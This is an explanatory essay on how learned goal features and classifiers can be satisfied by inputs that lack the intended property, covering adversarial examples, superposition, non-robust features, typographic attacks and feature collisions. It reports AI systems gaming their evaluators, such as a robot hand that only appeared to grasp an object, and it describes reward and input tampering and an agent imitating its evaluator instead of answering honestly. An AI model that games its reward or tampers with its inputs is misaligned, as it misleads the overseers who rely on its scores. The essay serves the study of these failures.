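# Inputs that satisfy a learned goal feature without having the property it was trained to detect

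## Goals defined on states and goals defined on learned features

A learned goal feature is a number that a neural network computes from observations. A high value counts as success for an agent or a search process. Engineers train the feature as a substitute for a fact that is hard to write as a formula but fairly easy to show by example, such as whether a robot is holding an object. Even if the feature matches the fact on every training example, other inputs can produce a high value when the fact does not hold.

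Something similar happens to animals. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. They put four bottles on open ground to see whether more beetles would come. According to their published note, quoted in WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in total. All six stayed until the researchers removed them. One held on to his bottle while ants bit him.

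Females of the species are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also golden brown, with little bumps near the base that reflected light similarly. Males search from the air, a meter or two above the ground, and Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that they ignored bottles of other shades. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) classes the case as miscategorization, in which an animal responds to a new object as if it were a familiar one because the two share the cues it uses for recognition. Responding to shared cues is often useful, since it helps prey recognize a new predator that resembles an old one. Before the bottles appeared, presumably nothing else in that landscape was large, brown, shiny and dimpled, so a male that followed those cues found a female.

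Trained networks make similar errors on similar material. *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles* describes networks trained to classify stimuli such as leaves and bark from the modeled signals of jewel-beetle photoreceptors, and then tested on the colored traps used to catch the beetles. The networks always classified one green trap as a leaf and most often classified one purple trap as bark, which is where females lay their eggs. Their classifications of another purple trap varied, even among networks of the same type, so the error there depended on the individual trained network.

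### The chain from state to score

Some notation makes the problem precise:

- s is the state: how the world, or the simulated environment, actually is at a moment.
- o(s) is the observation that the state gives rise to, for example a camera image.
- φ is the encoder, the learned part of a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, its features.
- g is the read-out, which turns the features into a single score.
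- P(s) is the intended property, the fact about the state that the designers want the goal to be about.

A state-space goal depends on the state itself: s counts as a success if and only if P(s) is true. A feature-space goal depends only on the features: s counts as a success if and only if g(φ(o(s))) ≥ τ, where τ is a success threshold. A false activation is a state that meets the feature-space goal and lacks the intended property. The set of all false activations is therefore

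F = { s : g(φ(o(s))) ≥ τ and P(s) is false }.

The opposite error, a state that has the property but scores below τ, is a miss.

Suppose the designers want a diamond to be in a room. P(s) is true when the diamond is there, o(s) is the picture from a camera on the wall, φ reduces the picture to a few hundred numbers, and g combines those numbers into a score for "diamond present". A glass replica in its place may score just as high, in which case the state with the replica belongs to F.

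A perfect fit to the training data means that the network has no false activations or misses on those data, but this is little evidence about F. Accuracy weights each state by how often it appears in the data, whereas a state can belong to F however rare it is. A detector that errs on one training image in a million may still have an enormous number of false activations among the states an agent could bring about.

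Because the score is a function of the state, a feature-space goal is formally a state-space goal with a property computed from the features in place of P. That property must treat two states alike whenever they have the same features, even if they differ in P (a feature collision). A feature-space goal can therefore match P on every state only if the features determine P(s), which is possible only if the observation does too.

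Ordinary training has this structure more or less by default. *Environmental goals*, an essay on the design of AI agents, uses the example of wanting one apricot on a plate. In that example, the agent receives a video feed of the room and a signal from a person who presses a button, not the apricot itself, and training shapes its behavior around those two inputs.

### Where the chain can fail

The observation may not show whether the property is present. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that looked better. A network fitted to those choices supplied the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a clip of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned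 instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object without touching it.

The evaluators' view lacked depth information. From the camera's angle, a hand in front of the object looked much the same as a hand around it, so the evaluators rewarded both. More exact inputs to the reward network would not have helped as long as its labels came from people looking at a flat picture. The team added thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. This changed o(s) but not the learning method.

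*The Pointers Problem* gives an example of the same gap with much higher stakes. An AI shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way in a country that the snapshots do not draw attention to, and the person ranks it about level with a world that has no genocide. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a formal constraint. It divides the variables of an environment into those that developers observe and those that are latent, or hidden from their direct observation, and notes that a training objective can depend directly only on the observed ones. In its example, developers see reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can check an answer about rainfall against the report, but they have no such check for an answer about sunshine, even if the AI can infer the sunshine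 quite well.

Sometimes the observation contains the difference but the encoder discards it. Encoders are meant to discard some information. According to *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), the encoding of a goal state should keep enough information to determine the best actions and discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. But the encoder learns what is relevant from a limited set of training cases. If no training image contains a glass replica, nothing in training pushes the encoder to preserve the fine pattern of light that distinguishes glass from diamond.

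An encoding can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) reports measurements from a task where an agent carries a cube to a goal position. A representation that preserved the signs of the relevant directions lost almost none of the information needed to choose a move (about 0.0003, where zero means no loss). Another representation lost about 0.23 because it did not distinguish between many situations that have the same value (expected future reward) but call for different moves.

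The beetles probably belong here, at least in part. A male in flight only glimpses the bottle, but a male sitting on it is touching a smooth glass object much larger than any female, and it still does not leave. Its senses presumably register the difference without affecting its behavior.

The read-out can fail even when the features are adequate. Designers fit g to the feature values that occur in training, so its output for other values is extrapolation. Suppose that brighter sparkle went with greater certainty that a diamond was present, so that g gives sparkle a positive weight. A strong lamp aimed at the camera then produces a sparkle value far above any in the training data, and g gives it a very high score, even though other features in the list would be enough to identify a lamp. In the preference experiments, the training loss constrained the predicted reward only through the pairs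 of clips that people had compared. For behavior unlike any of those clips, the prediction depended on how the network extrapolated.

The remedy depends on where the failure occurs. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes errors in the human feedback, illustrated by the hovering hand, from poor generalization by the reward model, and suggests that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit the model's mistakes. More feedback should help with a faulty encoder or read-out if the evaluators can recognize the bad cases. It does not help with an inadequate camera if the evaluators are looking through the same one. The boundary between encoder and read-out is less definite, because in a deep network it can be placed at almost any layer, and a difference that φ has lost at a late layer may still exist at an earlier one.

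### Encoders outside and inside the agent

In the work of Christiano and colleagues, the encoder was outside the agent. One network, the policy, chose the actions, and a separate network, the reward model, predicted reward from observations and actions. Training adjusted the policy to raise the predicted reward. A false activation of such a reward model affects the agent through training, by reinforcing whatever behavior produced it, and the agent need not represent the reward model at all. Developers train language models against learned reward models in a broadly similar way.

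The encoder can also be part of the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes shown to them as images. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairings, with 100 episodes for each. Reward was not shaping the agents' behavior at that stage, so any preference had to come from what they had learned.

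The preferences were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. This is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal of its own, built on learned features, in situations that its training never covered. Because the evidence is behavioral, it does not show which internal numbers make up the goal feature.

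### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the usual example, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The agent in this story followed a second property, Q, "being at the usual location", which coincided with P throughout training. It did not mistake anything for a coin. In a false activation, the feature responds to P but also to some states without P. A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether the system misses real instances of P. The coin agent passed over a real coin, whereas an object that the robot hand had really grasped would still have looked grasped, and the beetles presumably still responded to females.

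Existing definitions do not make this distinction clearly. Friedl and colleagues say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it performs optimally by the training objective on the training distributions, but on new distributions performs optimally by some other objective and very badly by the original one. They do not specify how badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a similar gap in an earlier definition by Di Langosco and colleagues, which formally specifies goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. A deeper difficulty is that one can always define Q as "whatever raises the score", which makes every false activation a faithful pursuit of Q. The distinction is informative only when someone can describe Q without mentioning the feature and use that description to predict new behavior.

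Some cases fit either description. Suppose that an agent trained on red crosses heads for a black cross. It may have a feature for red crosses that the black cross activates falsely, or a feature for crosses of any color. Its route through the maze looks the same either way, so one would have to examine the features themselves to tell which it has.

The hovering hand raises the same question about the evaluators, because "looks grasped from this camera" is a describable Q. Friedl and colleagues prove two relevant results for agents that answer questions and are marked by an evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will answer as the evaluator would, and not honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally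 capable agents may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. Either way, a hand that only seems to hold the object is a false activation relative to the designers' intention, but the theorems show that the cause can lie entirely in the judgments used to train the feature, with no error in the learning.

### Reward tampering

An agent can also get a high score by interfering with the process that produces the score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They illustrate both in a grid world where the task is to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area.

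Tampering with the function can be modeled by adding tiles that control how much reward the agent gets for a rock and for a diamond. An agent that steps on the tiles can set both values to +1 and then collect reward for rocks as well as diamonds. In the notation above, the agent has replaced g with another function. This is one of the things people call wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains.

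To model tampering with the inputs, they let the agent add fake diamonds to its own field of view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. In another example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In both examples, the reward function is intact but receives bad information.

Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one way of gaming a reward function and point out that other ways involve no tampering. If a reward function assigns an unintended high reward to certain states, the agent can go to those states. This is the simplest form of false activation, in which only s changes and φ, g and the camera work as before.

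Input tampering overlaps with false activation. If an agent tapes a picture of a diamond to a camera's lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture is part of the state, the diamond is absent and the score is high, so the state belongs to F. Because the camera still works as before in such cases, Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by the relation between the observation and the task-relevant features of the state. They count a change in this relation as tampering when it goes beyond the range the designers intended, so an agent that turns its head changes the relation without tampering. Tampering with the function does not produce false activation, because the definition of F holds g fixed. A state that scores high only because the agent has replaced g does not belong to F.

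Preventing tampering therefore does not necessarily prevent false activation. In one design that Everitt and colleagues analyze, the agent evaluates simulated futures with its current reward function. Under certain assumptions, the agent then gains nothing by changing the function later, though an agent that wants to preserve the current function might. But if the current function gives a high score to a glass replica, the agent will rate a simulated future containing the replica as highly as one containing the diamond. The essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* says that a related design, which puts the reward function inside the agent's optimization loop, gets around only the easy version of the wireheading problem.

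Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's utility should depend on the model of the environment it infers, and not directly on its observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens does not believe there is a diamond in the room, so it gains no utility from the picture. Everitt and colleagues agree that this can remove the incentive to tamper with inputs, provided that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Those beliefs may be encoded only in the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which is hard to interpret. If the reward function misinterprets some of these states, the agent may be able to collect reward by putting itself into them, in which case the false activation arises from its internal state instead of its observations.

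## How an input can activate a feature without the property

The beer bottles attracted beetles by accident, but anyone who has a neural network's weights can construct misleading inputs on purpose. The network is a mathematical function, so they can use calculus to work out how its output depends on each part of the input.

### Gradient ascent on an input

A network's layers consist of units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. Training works by calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Researchers can run the same calculation on the input instead. They hold the weights fixed, pick a unit whose activation on input x is a(x), and compute the gradient ∇a(x), which lists for every pixel how fast the activation would rise as that pixel got brighter. They then change each pixel slightly, in proportion to its entry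 in the list:

x_new = x + α∇a(x),

where α is a small step size. They repeat this until the activation is high enough. The method is called gradient ascent.

No step of the procedure checks whether the input has the intended property. If the unit is a "diamond present" score, gradient ascent changes the picture in whichever way raises the score fastest. Painting in a diamond would also raise the score, but there is no reason to expect that to be the fastest way.

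Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used AlexNet, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, they adjusted the image along the gradient until AlexNet assigned it to a chosen category with 99.99% confidence. People could not recognize anything in most of these images.

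They got similar results without gradients, by mutating images at random and keeping those that scored higher. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the images reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was harder. When they mutated pixels individually, median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. When they used an encoding that tends to produce symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations.

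The evolved patterns often contained some real feature of the category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and many images repeated one such element many times. Removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little, so it was apparently adding up the parts, with their arrangement having little effect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to learn boundaries between categories. The region classified as "baseball" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of baseballs, so an image can lie deep inside the region without resembling any of those photographs.

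A stricter version of the method starts from an ordinary photograph and limits how much each pixel can change, so that people see almost no difference. If the network's output still changes, the altered photograph is an adversarial example. The usual technique is projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that exceeded the limit back within it.

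In both versions, researchers usually edit the image file directly. This shows which inputs the encoder and read-out get wrong, but not that any arrangement of objects in front of a camera would produce those inputs, which a false activation in the world requires.

### Why tiny changes add up

Changes too small to notice can have a large effect, even on a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

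Suppose the unit has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 gray image with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that each pixel changes by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the activation, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the size of the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as large.

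Whether a shift of 1.0 is large depends on how much the activation normally varies. If pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the activation would also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the shift would be four standard deviations. Neighboring pixels in real images are correlated, so this is only a rough guide.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of the calculation. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a change of ε per input, the activation can grow by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The paper uses this result in a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

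They tested the attack on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2%. This fits the arithmetic, since random changes almost never line up with the weights.

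Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found instead that they lay in different regions in practice, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack's direction than along a random direction. The arithmetic still holds for each weighted sum inside a network, but a single gradient describes the network's behaviour only near the input where it was computed, which is probably part of why attacks with many small steps work better.

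The calculation also does not explain why a detector for diamonds should respond to patterns unrelated to diamonds. It shows only that a change aligned with the weights has a large effect, and any detector must respond strongly to something.

### Features that share dimensions

One possible reason is that networks store more features than they have room to keep apart. Suppose a layer has d units. A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of their activations, so that the layer's state is

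h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction, a list of d numbers with length 1. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. Many more can be nearly at right angles, however, and a network can get away with using them if only a few features are active at a time. This arrangement is called superposition.

Superposition is useful when a network has to compute many outputs from a smaller layer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 category scores from a layer of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from a layer of 4,096 numbers.

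The cost is interference. To read feature j, a later part of the network measures how far h extends in the direction vⱼ, which gives

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

Here vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. The reading is therefore the feature's own activation plus a contribution from every other active feature that overlaps with it.

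Suppose that feature j stands for "diamond present" and there is no diamond, so aⱼ = 0. Ten other features are each active at 1, and each has an overlap of 0.1 with feature j. The reading for feature j is 0 + 10 × (1 × 0.1) = 1.0, the same as a real diamond would produce if no other feature were active.

This overlap seldom matters on ordinary inputs. If one or two overlapping features are active, the reading is 0.1 or 0.2, and the network can learn to ignore anything below, say, 0.5. Even ten active features would typically total only about 0.3 if their overlaps had random signs. A reading of 1.0 requires an input that activates the right ten together. Gradient ascent finds such an input even if nobody has identified the features, because the gradient of the reading includes each pixel's effect through all ten.

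### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They began with toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct all 100. Such a network packs in more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then altered the inputs by 10% of their average length, in the most damaging direction as estimated by a gradient step.

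Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. The trend had one dip, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have weakened the trend.

In the reverse experiment, toy networks trained on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair examined closely, the ordinary network's features overlapped about twice as much on average as the robust network's. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

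The evidence from a real network is weaker, because nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that reconstruction should be harder when more features overlap. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 that had been trained to resist stronger attacks, which suggests less superposition. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap less.

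In the last stage of the network, normal images activated 126 dictionary features on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. The account predicts such an increase, but the one-step attack raised the number only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task in which the right answer can always be calculated. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. After an attack, the researchers can add up each block again. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not, so every success was a false activation by an exact standard.

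Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions than classes. When it had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to keep the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempts failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes rose. These results are the clearest evidence that superposition is enough to cause the problem.

They also derived a formula for the best attack from the overlaps, and the attacks that gradient descent found matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The close agreement is less impressive than it looks because the toy network is linear, so the gradient that the attack follows is built from almost the same terms as the formula.

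The next experiment used image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. For each successful attack, it compared the effects on classes other than the original and the target with the effects that the overlaps in the final layer would predict. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer also cut the classifier's accuracy on normal images to 59%, compared with 89% for ten dimensions.

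A strong penalty on large weights can produce the same effect without a deliberately narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Developers often use milder penalties of this type. But attacks also succeeded where the correlation was low, so overlap between classes in the last layer cannot fully explain them. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

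### Real patterns that people do not see

The main rival explanation is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these patterns.

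"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines non-robust features for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each x. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

For example, suppose that photographs with a diamond are on average 0.02 brighter than photographs without one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that brightness varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.005. A cut-off halfway between the averages is two standard deviations from each, so if brightness is normally distributed, it would classify about 98% of photographs correctly. Brightening the photographs without a diamond by 0.02 and dimming those with one by the same amount would reverse most of these classifications,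 and few people would notice the change.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that real datasets contain such features by altering each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeling the image with that class. The new dataset looks mislabeled to a person, because a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. It had therefore learned features from the altered images that also help identify the correct class in normal ones.

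A harder version moved every class to a fixed other class, so the images' visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They built a dataset meant to keep only the features that a robust classifier uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. This result has held up less well. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a classifier trained on such a dataset classified 42.2% of images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A classifier trained directly on adversarial examples got 61.6% right at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether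 non-robust features are useful at all. Crawford and colleagues offer a less drastic explanation, which is that the classifier had learned non-robust features again because the choice of training dataset doesn't fully control which features a network uses.

Like the coin agent's "usual location", a non-robust feature coincided with the intended property throughout training. But nobody can describe a non-robust feature in words, so a person inspecting the training data could not spot it.

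### Whether both explanations can hold

The explanations lead to different predictions. If superposition is the cause, giving a network enough dimensions for all its features should help against attacks, even if the training data stays the same. Attacks should activate many unrelated features at once, and they should transfer between networks only if the networks arrange their features similarly. If non-robust features are the cause, extra dimensions should not help much, because the network could still learn the same patterns from the data. Attacks should contain information that a new network can learn from, and they should transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

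Each of these causes can make a model vulnerable without the other. In the simplest version of Stevinson and colleagues' task, the numbers are independent, so there are no hidden patterns to exploit, yet a compressed network is vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. It has no compressed layer and learns the statistics of the data correctly, but it is still vulnerable because small changes in some directions greatly affect the classification.

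Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks on real classifiers use patterns in the data. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If the change also affected the other four, it had presumably altered a pattern that all of them had learned. If not, the team called it a bug of the first network.

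The mixture depended on the size of the change. At up to 3/255 per pixel, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The bugs were also fragile. Random cropping, rotation and similar edits restored the original answer for 86% of a set of attacks built not to work on other networks, but for under 5% of normal attacks. Classifiers trained on relabeled images of this type did no better than chance, which confirms that such attacks contain nothing useful about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2019.

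Attacks that exploit superposition can also transfer between networks, so transfer is not necessarily evidence against superposition. In the toy task, Stevinson and colleagues found that 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated data, and 98% when strong correlations in the data had forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Their image classifiers also developed similar overlaps from different random starts. In the test that Crawford and colleagues used, an attack that works through shared overlaps would look like one that exploits a pattern in the data.

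The two causes may also operate in the same attack. A pattern in the data can be fragile partly because of how a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues note that whether the same feature is robust or brittle could depend on whether its direction is at right angles to those that matter for the decision. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabeled dogs similarly, suggesting that the alterations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Both causes are most likely real, but how much each contributes in a large network is unknown, and will probably stay unknown until someone can change superposition in such a network without changing anything else.

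### Written labels

Some inputs can mislead a model without a carefully computed pattern. OpenAI's 2021 paper *Multimodal neurons* describes units in CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, that respond to a concept in several forms. One "finance" unit responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated the unit, and CLIP classified the poodle as a piggy bank.

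The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows a simpler case, an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the idea for these "typographic attacks" came from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and had noticed that it was learning to read.

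The note is an object in front of a camera, so the apple with its note is a false activation in the full sense. The unit or score covers a broader concept than the designers wanted, roughly "anything to do with iPods", and the word and the object presumably often appear together in pictures from the internet. This can explain the activation without fragile patterns or accidental overlaps.

These errors may come mainly from the read-out. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a list of candidate captions, and better-worded captions make the errors considerably less common. This suggests that CLIP's features do distinguish an iPod from an apple with a note on it, but that a choice between "apple" and "iPod" does not reveal the distinction.

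### How far adversarial training helps

The obvious remedy is to train on the misleading inputs with their correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding their fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. In each round, the evolutionary algorithm produced new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, the median confidence for new fooling images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same type of pattern generator into an "artificial pattern" class, so it had learned, at least in part, to recognize the generator's style.

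For each training image, adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within a set limit, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the changed image. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, the network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4%.

Progress since then has been real but limited. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of normal images correctly and 75.28% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. An ordinary classifier gets almost nothing right at that limit; the one that Crawford and colleagues tested got 0.7%. Averages across the leaderboard are considerably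 lower than the best result:

| Test and limit per pixel | Robust models | Mean accuracy, normal images | Mean accuracy, attacked images | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the robust models often have weaker designs. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar design, the robust ones were less accurate on normal images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Both explanations predict some loss, because a classifier that stops using non-robust features loses real information, and one that reduces superposition can represent fewer features.

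The protection also weakens quickly beyond the limit used in training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues tested classified 61.6% of images correctly with changes of up to 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Changes of 32/255 are visible, but they do not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

A handwritten note falls outside these limits because it changes a small part of the image by a large amount. A classifier can also resist small changes without categorizing things as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes from tests of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Robustness only to small changes leaves a serious gap for a goal feature, because an agent that can rearrange its surroundings can change pixels by more than 8/255.

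## When different states produce the same features

Adversarial examples arise when a network responds strongly to an irrelevant change, but a network can also fail to respond to a relevant one. If replacing the diamond with glass leaves every feature unchanged, the state with the replica gets the same score as the state with the diamond.

### Why no read-out can repair a collision

Two states s₁ and s₂ form an exact collision if P(s₁) is true, P(s₂) is false and φ(o(s₁)) = φ(o(s₂)). They form a near collision if the distance between their feature lists is at most some small number δ.

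In an exact collision, s₁ and s₂ have the same list of features, f, so the read-out gives both states the same score, g(f). If g(f) ≥ τ, then s₂ is a false activation. If g(f) < τ, then s₁ is a miss. One of these errors must occur, whatever g is.

More training data for g, a larger read-out, another threshold or a vote among several read-outs cannot separate s₁ from s₂, because the result is still a function of f. Randomness does not help either. If a read-out accepts f with probability p, it is wrong about s₂ with probability p and about s₁ with probability 1 − p, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The designers have to change φ or o(s), for instance by retraining the encoder or adding a second camera.

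Training usually determines which of the two errors occurs. If the data contain a thousand diamonds and one replica, all with features f, rejecting f causes a thousand errors and accepting it causes one. The most accurate read-out therefore accepts the replica.

In a near collision, g can still give the two states different scores. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between features, and the features are δ apart, the scores differ by at most Lδ. With L = 10 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A steeper read-out could separate the scores further, but it would also amplify any noise in the features.

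In a small example, an encoder turns three numbers into two, (x₁ + x₂, x₃), and the property is "x₁ exceeds x₂". The inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) both give (2, 1), although only the first has the property. Every input of the form (1 + t, 1 − t, 1) also gives (2, 1), but the property holds only when t is positive. An agent scored on these features gets the same score for every value of t, so if a negative t is easier to bring about, the agent can do that without lowering its score.

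Two features are enough to detect the property here. The encoder (x₁ − x₂, x₃) also returns two numbers, and the first determines whether an input has the property. It still gives some different inputs the same features, such as (2, 0, 1) and (5, 3, 1), but only when both inputs have the property or both lack it.

### Where collisions come from

A linear layer that turns n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, has at least n − m independent directions along which its input can change without affecting its output. A 224-by-224-pixel color image consists of 150,528 numbers, and many image networks reduce it to a few hundred or a few thousand.

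A network can also merge different inputs without reducing the number of dimensions. A ReLU unit, the most common simple type, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so inputs of −1 and −50 both become 0. Pooling also merges inputs by replacing a small patch of values with one number, often the largest, which discards its position in the patch. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, name ReLU units and subsampling as ways networks lose differences between inputs.

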